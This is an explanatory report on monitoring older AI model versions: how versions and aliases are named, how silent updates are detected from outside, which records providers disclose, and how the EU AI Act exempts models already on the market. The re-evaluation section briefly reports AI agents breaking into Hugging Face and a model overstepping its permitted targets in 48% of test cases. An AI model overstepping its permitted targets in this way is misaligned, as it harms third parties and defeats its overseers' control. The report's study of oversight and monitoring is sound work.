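# Monitoring older AI model versions after a newer release

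## What happens to an older AI model when a newer one is released

When a company releases a new AI model, its earlier models usually stay in service, some for a few more weeks and others for years. Businesses keep running products on them, and many people who use those products never learn which model produces the answers. Monitoring older versions means finding out where these models still run, what they can do, how people use and misuse them, and whether the protections around them still work.

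### Versions and the routes to them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Training determines the weights. A version is one identifiable state of a model as its developer offers it to users. A snapshot, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07, is a version that has its own identifier and should not change. The shorter name gpt-5 is an alias, which OpenAI can later point at a different snapshot, so users can't always tell from the name alone which version is running.

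The service around a model can change even when its weights stay fixed. OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company's public record of changes for software developers, reports that on 3 February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster without changing the weights. On 13 March it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 took in images, which could improve some results. It therefore helps to distinguish a version from its deployments, of which there can be many. Each deployment is the version running in a particular place with its own settings, filters, tools and users.

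Users can access a model version in four ways. In a chat product such as ChatGPT, the developer decides which models appear on the menu. Through an application programming interface (API), another company's software sends requests to the developer's computers and specifies a version, so the customer can keep using an old one for as long as the developer runs it. A cloud host such as Amazon Bedrock runs other developers' models on its own platform, sometimes with later retirement dates. Users can also download some models. OpenAI's *Models*, a catalogue for developers, lists gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that fits on one high-end graphics chip. Anyone who has the file can keep using it, and OpenAI cannot turn it off.

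An older model can remain available through the API after it leaves the chat app. GPT-5 left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but its API access did not change, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. This gave API customers almost ten more months with it. Similarly, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced the reasoning model o3's retirement from ChatGPT in May 2026, and o3 stays available through the API until December.

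### Tests before release and monitoring after it

Before releasing a model, developers run safety evaluations, which test what the model can do, or tends to do, that could cause harm. For example, they may test whether it can help someone break into a computer network, or whether it goes beyond the limits of the task a user gave it. The developer usually publishes the results in a system card, a document released with the model that also describes its safeguards.

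A safeguard is a measure that limits harmful use or behaviour. Some safeguards are trained into the model's weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, so copies of the weights include them. Others, such as a filter that screens requests and answers, are part of the deployment, and whoever runs the model can add, update or omit them.

A system card describes a model at its launch. Post-release monitoring covers watching how people use the model, looking for abuse, recording incidents and testing the model again. Much of this depends on logs. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, an independent profile of that model from September 2026, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and customers who get OpenAI's approval can have it retain no data.

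A developer can also introduce new monitoring with a new model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with "misalignment monitoring", a set of checks that run while the model works through a task as an agent. A check can raise a safety alert or stop the conversation for review. OpenAI listed this monitoring among the changes developers should consider when migrating to Astra, which suggests that requests to earlier models had not been monitored this way.

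### Active, deprecated, shutdown

OpenAI sorts the models in its API into three states. An active model is available and has no announced retirement. A deprecated model has an announced retirement, but customers can use it until its shutdown date. Once a model is shut down, OpenAI no longer accepts requests for it through the standard API, though in some cases developers can arrange dedicated capacity and keep using it.

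Deprecation is an announcement. It does not change the model or reduce its abilities, and it does not by itself move users to a newer one, so a deprecated model needs as much monitoring after the notice as before.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses four states. Its *Model deprecations* lists active, deprecated and retired, with much the same meanings, and adds "legacy" for a model that will get no more updates and might be deprecated later. In early December 2026 no model in its table had that label. Claude Opus 4.6 counted as active, although Anthropic had since released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Deprecations* still defined "legacy" in nearly the same way, but the three states OpenAI listed in November do not include it.

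Google's labels are harder to rely on. Its *Gemini deprecations* defines a deprecation as the announcement that Google no longer supports a model and will shut it down in the near future. But when Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026, it also routed all API requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Three weeks earlier, Google had closed its Gemini 2.5 models to new users but said they were "not deprecated" and would stay up until further notice. An observer who searched Google's notes for deprecated models would therefore have found Gemini 3.7 Flash, which no longer answered API requests, but missed the Gemini 2.5 models that were still running.

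For monitoring, a broader definition works better than any of these labels. A legacy version is a version that still runs somewhere after its developer has released a successor. This includes Opus 4.6, the Gemini 2.5 models, and Claude Opus 3, which is formally retired but which Anthropic still offers to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API.

### How long old and new versions run together

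OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and shut it down in the API three years and seven months later, on 23 October 2026, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks support dates for software. The name covers more than one snapshot. OpenAI told developers it would shut down the original, gpt-4-0314, on 26 March 2026. A later snapshot, gpt-4-0613, lasted until October.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in the API on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.1 on 13 November. It plans to shut GPT-5 down on 11 December 2026. If OpenAI keeps to that date, GPT-5 will have been the newest model in its line for 14 weeks and a legacy version for nearly 13 months, or about four-fifths of its time in the API.

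GPT-5.2-Codex, a variant for programming, was available for a much shorter time. OpenAI released it on 18 December 2025, added it to the API on 14 January 2026 and shut it down on 23 July. Its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, entered the API on 24 February, so even this model overlapped with its successor for five months. The general-purpose GPT-5.2 was still active in late November.

Claude and Gemini models show a similar spread. Anthropic's table gives retirement dates but no release dates, so the Claude start dates below come from the snapshot identifiers and may be a few days off.

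| Model | Start | End of API service | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 43 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | 23 July 2026 | 7 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
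| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | None set in September 2026; past users only | Open |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 (requests rerouted) | 8 weeks |

These dates apply to the developers' own APIs. Dates can differ even within one company. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer found a retirement date of 20 October 2026 for that model on Google's cloud platform but none on the Gemini API.

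Providers release new models often and keep old ones available for a long time, so many versions are in service at once. On 26 November 2026, OpenAI's API served twelve numbered generations of GPT text models, by a count of the entries on endoflife.date: GPT-4o, 4.1, 5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6, 6.1 and 6.2. It also served the older o3. The count treats variants such as mini and Codex as part of their generation (GPT-5.3 remained only as Codex) and leaves out the downloadable gpt-oss models. Five of the twelve generations, and o3, already had shutdown dates. A week later, Anthropic's table listed 16 active Claude models and two deprecated ones, with six versions of Opus among them.

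Some customers have practical reasons to stay on an old model. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer pleaded with the company to keep the fine-tuned models, which customers had spent a lot of time training further for their own purposes. Another complained that a newer speech snapshot did not follow instructions properly and that the older one was still necessary. OpenAI gave reliability and simpler model selection as its reasons for the shutdowns, but some people who replied rejected those reasons outright. The thread does not show how many customers want to keep older models. Fine-tuning also complicates monitoring, because each tuned copy is another version that did not exist when the model's developer tested the original for launch.

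### Exempt, not re-evaluated, unmonitored

An older version can be exempt from a rule, untested since its release, or running somewhere that nobody monitors. People easily confuse these situations, partly because an exemption relates to a rule, testing to the version itself, and monitoring to the place where it runs.

A law or policy that exempts older models usually does so by date. The European Union's AI Act, for example, gives developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, qualifies for this grace period, but GPT-5 was released five days too late. Both models were available through the same API in November 2026, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027, before the grace period ends.

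Re-evaluation means testing a released version again, and each result applies to a particular snapshot and test. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model oversteps its permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. It ran the test on the new GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the live service. Sol overstepped in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The Sol figure does not show how often the model would overstep with its safeguards on, but it adds information that Sol's launch results could not have included, because the test did not yet exist. GPT-4o launched in 2024, also before the test existed, so its score is unknown unless someone has run the test on it since.

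Whether a model is monitored depends on how it is deployed. If a company runs gpt-oss-120b on its own machines, OpenAI doesn't see the requests, so nobody monitors them unless the company does. A cloud host serving the same weights may log and filter every request.

An older model can be legally exempt, unobserved, or without recent safety tests, in any combination. GPT-4.1 is exempt for now, but OpenAI can monitor its traffic. Researchers can run every new test on gpt-oss-120b while other copies of it run unobserved. A model can comply with every law in force and still have safety results that are two years old. All three situations could apply to an open-weight model from 2024 that was tested once at launch and now runs on a private server in Europe. Lawmakers can end an exemption, and anyone with access to a snapshot can test it again, but neither step reveals what people do with a copy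 on a private server.

People who monitor AI models must decide what to do about a version that its developer has replaced but others still use. Running every test on every old version after each release would be expensive when one API serves a dozen generations. If they do nothing, they are assuming that results from launch day still describe the risk.

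## Telling which version is running

Launch-day safety results describe a running model only if it is the model the developer tested. Customers and auditors often have few ways to check this besides reading the model name in the API's reply.

### What a model name can refer to

A model family, such as GPT-5, is a product line that can include several snapshots and aliases. The deployed system is everything that affects the answer: the weights and their numerical precision, the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's request), the filters, and the router that decides which model or server handles each request.

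Two requests reach the same version if the same weights, at the same precision, process both. They reach the same deployed system only if the system prompt, filters, routing and settings also match. We can therefore learn something about every deployment of a version by testing the bare model, but a result from a test with a filter on holds only while that filter stays in place.

A model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot whose weights Anthropic will not change, even though the name has no date. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 is also undated, but it is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model. Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two, so a developer applying the old rule would misread the new names. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview*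 said that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and recommended full snapshot names for live products.

A deployed system can change while the model version stays the same, for example when a provider keeps the weights but adds a new filter. Anthropic fixes the weights for each model ID, but its router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next word) can change, and it acknowledges that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. Sometimes the differences are larger. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so customers using the same model at the same moment could be dealing with different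 deployed systems. A changed system prompt can have a similar effect. Altered prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X three times in 2025.

If a provider keeps a name but puts new weights behind it, the version has changed, and the name was in practice an alias. This can happen even when the name includes a version number and looks like a snapshot. On 29 January 2026, the host Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size.

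A model run at lower precision is harder to classify. Hosts often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to make it cheaper to run. Rounding changes the stored numbers, so the rounded copy is a new version under the definition above, even if most of its answers are the same. If the safety results came from the unrounded weights, nobody knows how well they apply to the rounded copy until someone tests it, however slight the rounding.

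### What providers disclose

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) looks for ways an outsider could spot a silent update, which it defines as a change that materially affects users' experience without a public notice linking it to a named version and a date. It scores nine developers that run their own APIs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

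Their scorecard has 29 questions about version names, changelogs, chat products, retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring, plus four for hosts only. One rater answered them from public documents and ordinary API access, and collected more than 270 rows of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not score the companies independently, so we don't know how often two raters would have disagreed. Abraham and Bucknall looked for a counterexample wherever every company scored zero, so those zeros are probably the most reliable numbers in the paper.

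| What an outsider can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Terms of service that permit outside benchmarking | 3 of 9 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
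| A way to tie an API response to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |

Eight of the nine developers keep a changelog, but only two use it to point out changes that matter for safety. (The paper gives both three and four as the number that describe changes in individual models' behaviour.) Seven also run a chat product, and none discloses which dated snapshot the product runs on. A regulator who gets a dangerous answer from one of these chatbots therefore can't tell which API snapshot to test.

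The average score was 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Meta's API was partly behind a waiting list during the study, so the rater could not check everything. The scores measure public evidence, and a company may well keep better records internally.

The hosts appear to do better, with six of the seven meeting three of the four criteria, but four criteria are too few to distinguish them well. Only Together AI states the precision at which it runs each model. It serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a four-bit format, while Groq does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same model. Hosts can also add their own safeguards. Azure OpenAI, for example, applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. In 2025 Anthropic's *all models* told developers that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform.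 That assurance does not cover anything a host adds around the model, and customers cannot check it directly.

### Where the chain of custody breaks

Abraham and Bucknall looked for a chain of custody for AI models, similar to the record in a criminal case showing that the object in court is the one the police collected. For a model, the chain would connect the identifier that the API returns, the snapshot in the safety report, and the content policy that applied to that snapshot. They found no complete chain at any of the nine developers.

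Anthropic came closest. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the company ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from any of several internal snapshots, including snapshots without safeguards. Reporting the maximum is a cautious way to judge danger, but an auditor who repeats the test on the released model should not expect the same number.

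Even for a well-documented model such as GPT-5, an auditor may be unable to match published safety scores to a version in the API. OpenAI published a 40-page system card for GPT-5, with safety scores by category for several variants. The card uses the names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, whereas the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and nothing in the card links the two sets of names. The auditor could reasonably guess that the snapshot dated on launch day is one of the models in the card, but no public record confirms this. OpenAI's usage policies don't help either, because they cover the whole service and the auditor can't work out which revision applied to the system that OpenAI tested. OpenAI's terms also restrict using its service to build competing products, which might discourage the auditor from rerunning the tests.

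OpenAI could fix the naming problem by adding one line to the system card that tells the auditor which snapshot to request. The auditor would still have to take OpenAI's word that the API serves that snapshot with the prompt and filters used in the tests. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer with a public mechanism for checking this.

### One name, eleven models

Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under the alias deepseek-chat in about nineteen months. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) dates the first to 17 May 2024, when the alias moved to DeepSeek-V2-0517, and the tenth to 1 December 2025, when it moved to DeepSeek-V3.2. Two of the moves came a week apart, on 22 and 29 September 2025, so results from a test on 21 September were two models out of date by 29 September.

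On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name at an eleventh model, V4-Flash with its reasoning mode off, and announced that it would discontinue the name in July. The replacement, deepseek-v4-flash, has also changed models despite including a generation number. On 31 July DeepSeek put a retrained model with the same architecture and size behind it, and on 10 September it retired V4 Flash and routed the name to V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek moved the latest name, deepseek-flash, to an updated model on 17 October.

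DeepSeek announced each of these updates with a version and a date, so a customer who read the changelog could work out afterwards which model had answered on a given day. But the customer could not stay on the earlier model, at least not under any name listed in the log. Changelogs can also be wrong. In its entry for 20 January 2025, DeepSeek introduced deepseek-reasoner as the new R1 model, then told developers that they could use this name to call V3.

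### Detecting a change from outside

If a provider doesn't announce a version change, outsiders can still look for one by comparing the model's answers over time. One different answer proves little, because a model's wording is partly random. The tester has to collect many answers to the same prompts at two different times and test whether both sets could have come from the same version.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester sends a fixed set of prompts to a reference model and to the API in question, about ten times each. The test lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). It then calculates a distance:

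distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the API's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

If the two models are the same, answers from different sets should match about as often as answers from the same set, so the distance will be close to zero. To decide how large a distance is suspicious, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. An original distance larger than 95% of the shuffled ones counts as evidence that the models differ, and this threshold limits false alarms to about 5%.

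In simulations with 25 prompts, the test detected a change in 77.4% of trials in the median case. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. It detected every swap to a completely different model except some between members of the Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tried it in the summer of 2024 on 31 endpoints (addresses where a host serves a particular model) for four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. The most expensive audit cost 93 cents. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's released weights, even though the researchers accepted a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses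 that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and that the company did not see the results before publication.

A pass is weaker evidence than a fail. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, used the same test on three providers and found that what one of them sold as GPT-5 differed statistically from the official model. But the study warns that a pass shows only that the answers matched on the prompts tested, not that the provider is serving the right model.

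A tester can download an open-weight model and produce new reference answers at any time, but reference answers for a closed model have to come from the API itself, at a time when the tester trusts it. Someone who starts testing an older closed model only after its successor appears can detect later changes but can't show that the model still matches the one that launched.

### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

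Repeating full-length tests every hour is expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a much cheaper signal. Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x" and requested one token in reply. They averaged each token's log probability over each of two periods, then averaged the absolute differences across tokens. Random variation in the hardware shifts the numbers slightly, so they again used shuffling to decide whether the result was larger than chance would produce.

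To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 slightly altered copies of five open-weight models by training them a little further, removing some weights or adding noise. They report the results as an AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5.

Most APIs don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the reachable endpoints did. For the rest, Chauvin and colleagues developed a method that needs only the first token of an answer. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At the lowest randomness setting, a model nearly always gives the same first token to a given prompt, but on a border input it alternates between the tied tokens. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one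 of them appears. To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer.

In its simplest form, the test reports a change if a token turns up in one set of samples and never in the other. If there are *k* equally likely tokens and the tester takes *n₁* samples at the start and *n₂* later, the chance of a false alarm is at most

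*k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n₁* + *k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n₂*

If two tokens are tied, taking 50 samples at the start and three later gives a 25% chance of a false alarm, because the three later samples will all be the same token a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed. Taking ten later samples would reduce that chance to about 0.2%. The test is very unlikely to miss a broken tie, since the first 50 samples almost certainly contain both tokens. The researchers used five prompts with three later samples each and averaged the differences, which makes one unlucky prompt matter less.

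| Method | What the tester needs | AUC for small changes | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Full answers | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | First token of each answer | 0.9 | $2.20 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The border-input result comes from a later experiment with nine models instead of five, so small differences between the rows mean little. In that experiment, model equality testing did better with randomness turned down, reaching 0.88 for $67 a year.

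Both of the cheaper methods found changes in commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities on 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They set a high threshold for flagging a change, but had no independent record to check against. They asked four of the companies about suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The method found no changes on the 19 endpoints on OpenAI's own API, which is some evidence that OpenAI's snapshots stay fixed. It did flag a change to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure during the same period.

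The border-input trial was smaller, with 53 endpoints checked daily for 23 days. Eight changed, including one that Together AI switched from the Mistral model to Ministral, which is twice the size. This is the best confirmation that the method works outside the laboratory, because the company's changelog recorded the switch. But such a large change in size is about the easiest change to detect. The trial covered mostly cheap models, so it provides little evidence about the most expensive closed ones.

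These tests can show that something changed, but not what changed. A harmless software update and a weaker safety filter could produce the same result, and a filter that acts only on dangerous requests might never affect the answer to "x". A provider could also recognise the test prompts and return stored answers. For monitoring, the cheap methods are most useful for deciding when to run proper safety tests.

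### Contracts that restrict outside testing

The terms of service may forbid these checks. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere does so explicitly, by banning use of its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have clauses against building competing products, which a company could stretch to cover benchmarking. Together AI, which hosts models, bans benchmarking outright.

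The figure of six therefore depends on reading five contracts broadly. One case supports that reading. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, and a university researcher might be treated differently. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for benchmarking done in good faith for research, auditing or oversight, so that researchers don't have to rely on a company's goodwill.

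### Content hashes

A content hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. If even one bit of the file changes, so does the hash. Anyone who has the weights of an open model can calculate their hash and compare it with a published one.

Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps older ones available through its API. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest link between a name and a fixed model in their sample. They argue that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that Replicate is serving a bit-for-bit identical copy, which slightly overstates the case. The evaluator sees the hash that Replicate reports, not the file on its machines, and so still has to trust the company. The hash does make that trust more specific, because Replicate would be making a false statement if it knowingly changed the files and kept the old hash.

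A hash also doesn't cover anything outside the files it was calculated from, such as a filter or a router elsewhere in the service, and it doesn't show that the files were right to begin with. Gao and colleagues found that Replicate's Llama-3 70B gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. A hash would identify that deployment, but an evaluator who checked it every day would get the same string each time and wouldn't learn of the difference.

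Hashes are also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Slightly rounding the weights and replacing the whole model both produce a new hash, so someone still has to test the model to find out whether the change matters.

Cryptography could in principle prove that particular weights produced a particular answer, but this is currently too slow for a busy service. Chauvin and colleagues report that one system, zkLLM, needs several minutes to generate a proof for a fairly small model. A lighter method called TOPLOC has much lower overhead, but works only if the provider cooperates.

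### A minimum record for each version

To connect a running model to its safety results, a monitor needs at least the following. The counts come from Abraham and Bucknall.

| Field | Who publishes it |
|---|---|
| A fixed snapshot identifier | Five of nine developers document one that customers can pin |
| The snapshot behind each alias, with dates | Two of nine publish the current mapping |
| Numerical precision | Together AI, alone among the seven hosts |
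| A hash of the deployed files | Replicate |
| Identifiers and dates for the system prompt, filters and router | No developer reports in its API responses how it routed a request; two of nine flag safety-relevant changes in a changelog |
| The exact snapshot used in each safety evaluation | Anthropic, in part |

Some of these fields are easy to supply. A developer can send an alias to Anthropic's API and get back the snapshot's identifier and release time, according to *Mendapatkan Model*, a page in the Indonesian edition of the company's documentation. The API returns only the current snapshot, so a customer who wants to know where an alias pointed last March needs a response saved at that time.

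Customers can fill some of the gaps by storing the identifier returned with each response, keeping dated copies of their own system prompts and settings, and collecting answers to a fixed set of prompts on the day they start using a version. They cannot reconstruct changes to the provider's filters and routing, which matter most for a version whose weights no longer change. Providers have reasons to keep filter details private, since a full description could help people get around the filters. But they could publish an identifier and a date for each revision without revealing how the filters work, so that customers know when to test again.

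## Legal exemptions for models already on the market

A law could require developers to publish records like these and to test their models, but new laws often exempt products already on sale. This is called grandfathering, and the exemption can last for a limited time or until the product changes.

Some exemptions are permanent. Others end on a fixed date, when the product must comply or leave the market. Still others end when someone changes the product in a way the law treats as significant. A deadline encourages owners to comply or retire the product, while an exemption that ends with a significant change discourages them from making one, even if it would make the product safer.

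### Article 111 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4.1, can do many tasks. A system is a product built around a model, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. The Act calls a system high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment, or if it is a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 111 covers models and systems that were already on the market.

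*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", rewrote part of this article and took effect on 27 July 2026. The table follows the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* and takes the high-risk dates from the Omnibus.

| Already on the market | Cut-off | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
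| High-risk systems for listed uses | 2 December 2027 | Nothing until a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Nothing until a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | As in the two rows above | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| Systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |
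| Components of certain large EU databases and IT systems | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |

The new wording of Article 111 ties the cut-off for high-risk systems to the date on which Chapter III of the Act applies, but many web pages still give the old date of 2 August 2026. *Article 111*, a page on the unofficial website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, prints the old and new wording one after the other. Parts of Chapter III apply on different dates, so the table uses the natural reading, which gives each class of system its own cut-off.

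The Omnibus therefore exempted more systems as well as delaying the high-risk rules. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 will not have to meet the high-risk requirements unless it significantly changes the tool's design. Under the old text, a tool launched after 1 August 2026 would have had to comply.

The exemption also covers copies that the company sells later, as long as the design stays the same. According to the Omnibus's recitals, which explain how to read the law, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a given "type and model" lawfully reached the market. This rule makes sense for manufactured machines, but software doesn't depend on a production line that wears out, so a company could keep adding customers to an exempt tool for years.

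An exempt high-risk system is also exempt from the Act's monitoring rules, including the requirement that its provider collect and analyse information about its performance after sale. The bans in Article 5 still apply. From 2 December 2026, they cover the use of any AI system, old or new, to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

### What the Commission can do before August 2027

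The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that providers of models placed on the market since 2 August 2025 have had to comply from the start, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks, order a withdrawal or recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

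It is less clear how far these powers apply to models that have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that from August 2026, fines will apply to providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". On its own, that wording could include the provider of an older model. But the same guidelines repeat the 2027 deadline, and it would be hard to justify a fine in 2026 for paperwork that the law doesn't require until 2027.

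Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying or to investigate systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. The Commission can investigate systemic risk even if the provider has broken no rule. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to reduce the risk, and it can also restrict or recall a model. Article 111 postpones providers' obligations but does not mention the Commission's powers, so the Commission could arguably test a dangerous older model now. A provider could reply that a grace period means little if the regulator can recall the model during it. The guidelines do not settle the point, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

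Even on the wider reading, this power applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of total computation. Older models below that threshold would fall outside the power unless the Commission individually designated them as having systemic risk.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and says it may use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough. The office is free to ask about older models in these discussions, but it may not have the staff to do so often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the planned staffing inadequate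 and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office new powers over systems such as ChatGPT, where the system's provider or another company in the same group made the underlying model. The Office can inspect premises and order a company to keep any data and documents the Office needs to check compliance. The power to order preservation could be valuable for older versions, because a company may otherwise delete the evidence on its normal schedule. OpenAI, for example, normally deletes its abuse-monitoring logs after 30 days. But the Office can use the preservation power only to check compliance with rules that already apply to the system.

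### When a high-risk system loses its exemption

Article 111 does not define a "significant change" in design, but a recital of the original Act equates it in substance with "substantial modification". The Act defines that term as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the rules before sale), and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

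This definition fits exempt systems badly because they may never have had a conformity assessment. Without an assessment to show which changes the provider planned, a regulator would have to compare the old and new designs directly and decide whether the difference affects the risks that the Act covers.

Suppose a recruitment tool runs on an older language model and its maker wants to switch to a newer one. The newer model might rank applicants differently, so the switch could well count as a significant change. If so, the maker would have to meet all the high-risk requirements after switching but none while it kept the old model, which would give it a reason not to switch.

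The size of this reward depends on how the maker gets the model. If the maker uses an API, it will have to switch when the developer eventually retires the model. Most of the API models in the first section's table lasted between 7 and 25 months, so an exemption that depends on one of them may not last long either. A maker that runs an open-weight model on its own machines faces no retirement date and could keep the same design indefinitely. Switching models before the December 2027 cut-off doesn't end the exemption, so makers also have a reason to switch shortly before then and keep the new model afterwards.

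### When an updated model is still the same model

For general-purpose models, the exemption depends on what counts as one model. Under the European Commission's broad definition, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that builds general abilities from a huge amount of data. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model. The Commission's guidelines apply the 2027 deadline to an older model throughout this life, so an update released in 2026 can have the same deadline.

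The guidelines also set a training-compute threshold above which a modified model counts as new. But Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that this threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider. The original provider's own work after pre-training never produces a new model, however much it adds.

The law can therefore treat many of what this report calls versions as one model, so a version's release date alone does not show whether it is exempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came out three days after the cut-off, but its predecessor, Opus 4, came out in May 2025. If both came from the same pre-training run, Opus 4.1 could share Opus 4's grace period. GPT-5 also came out after the cut-off, but it too could share an earlier model's grace period if OpenAI built it on that model's pre-training run. Developers seldom disclose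 which versions share a run, so outsiders usually cannot check.

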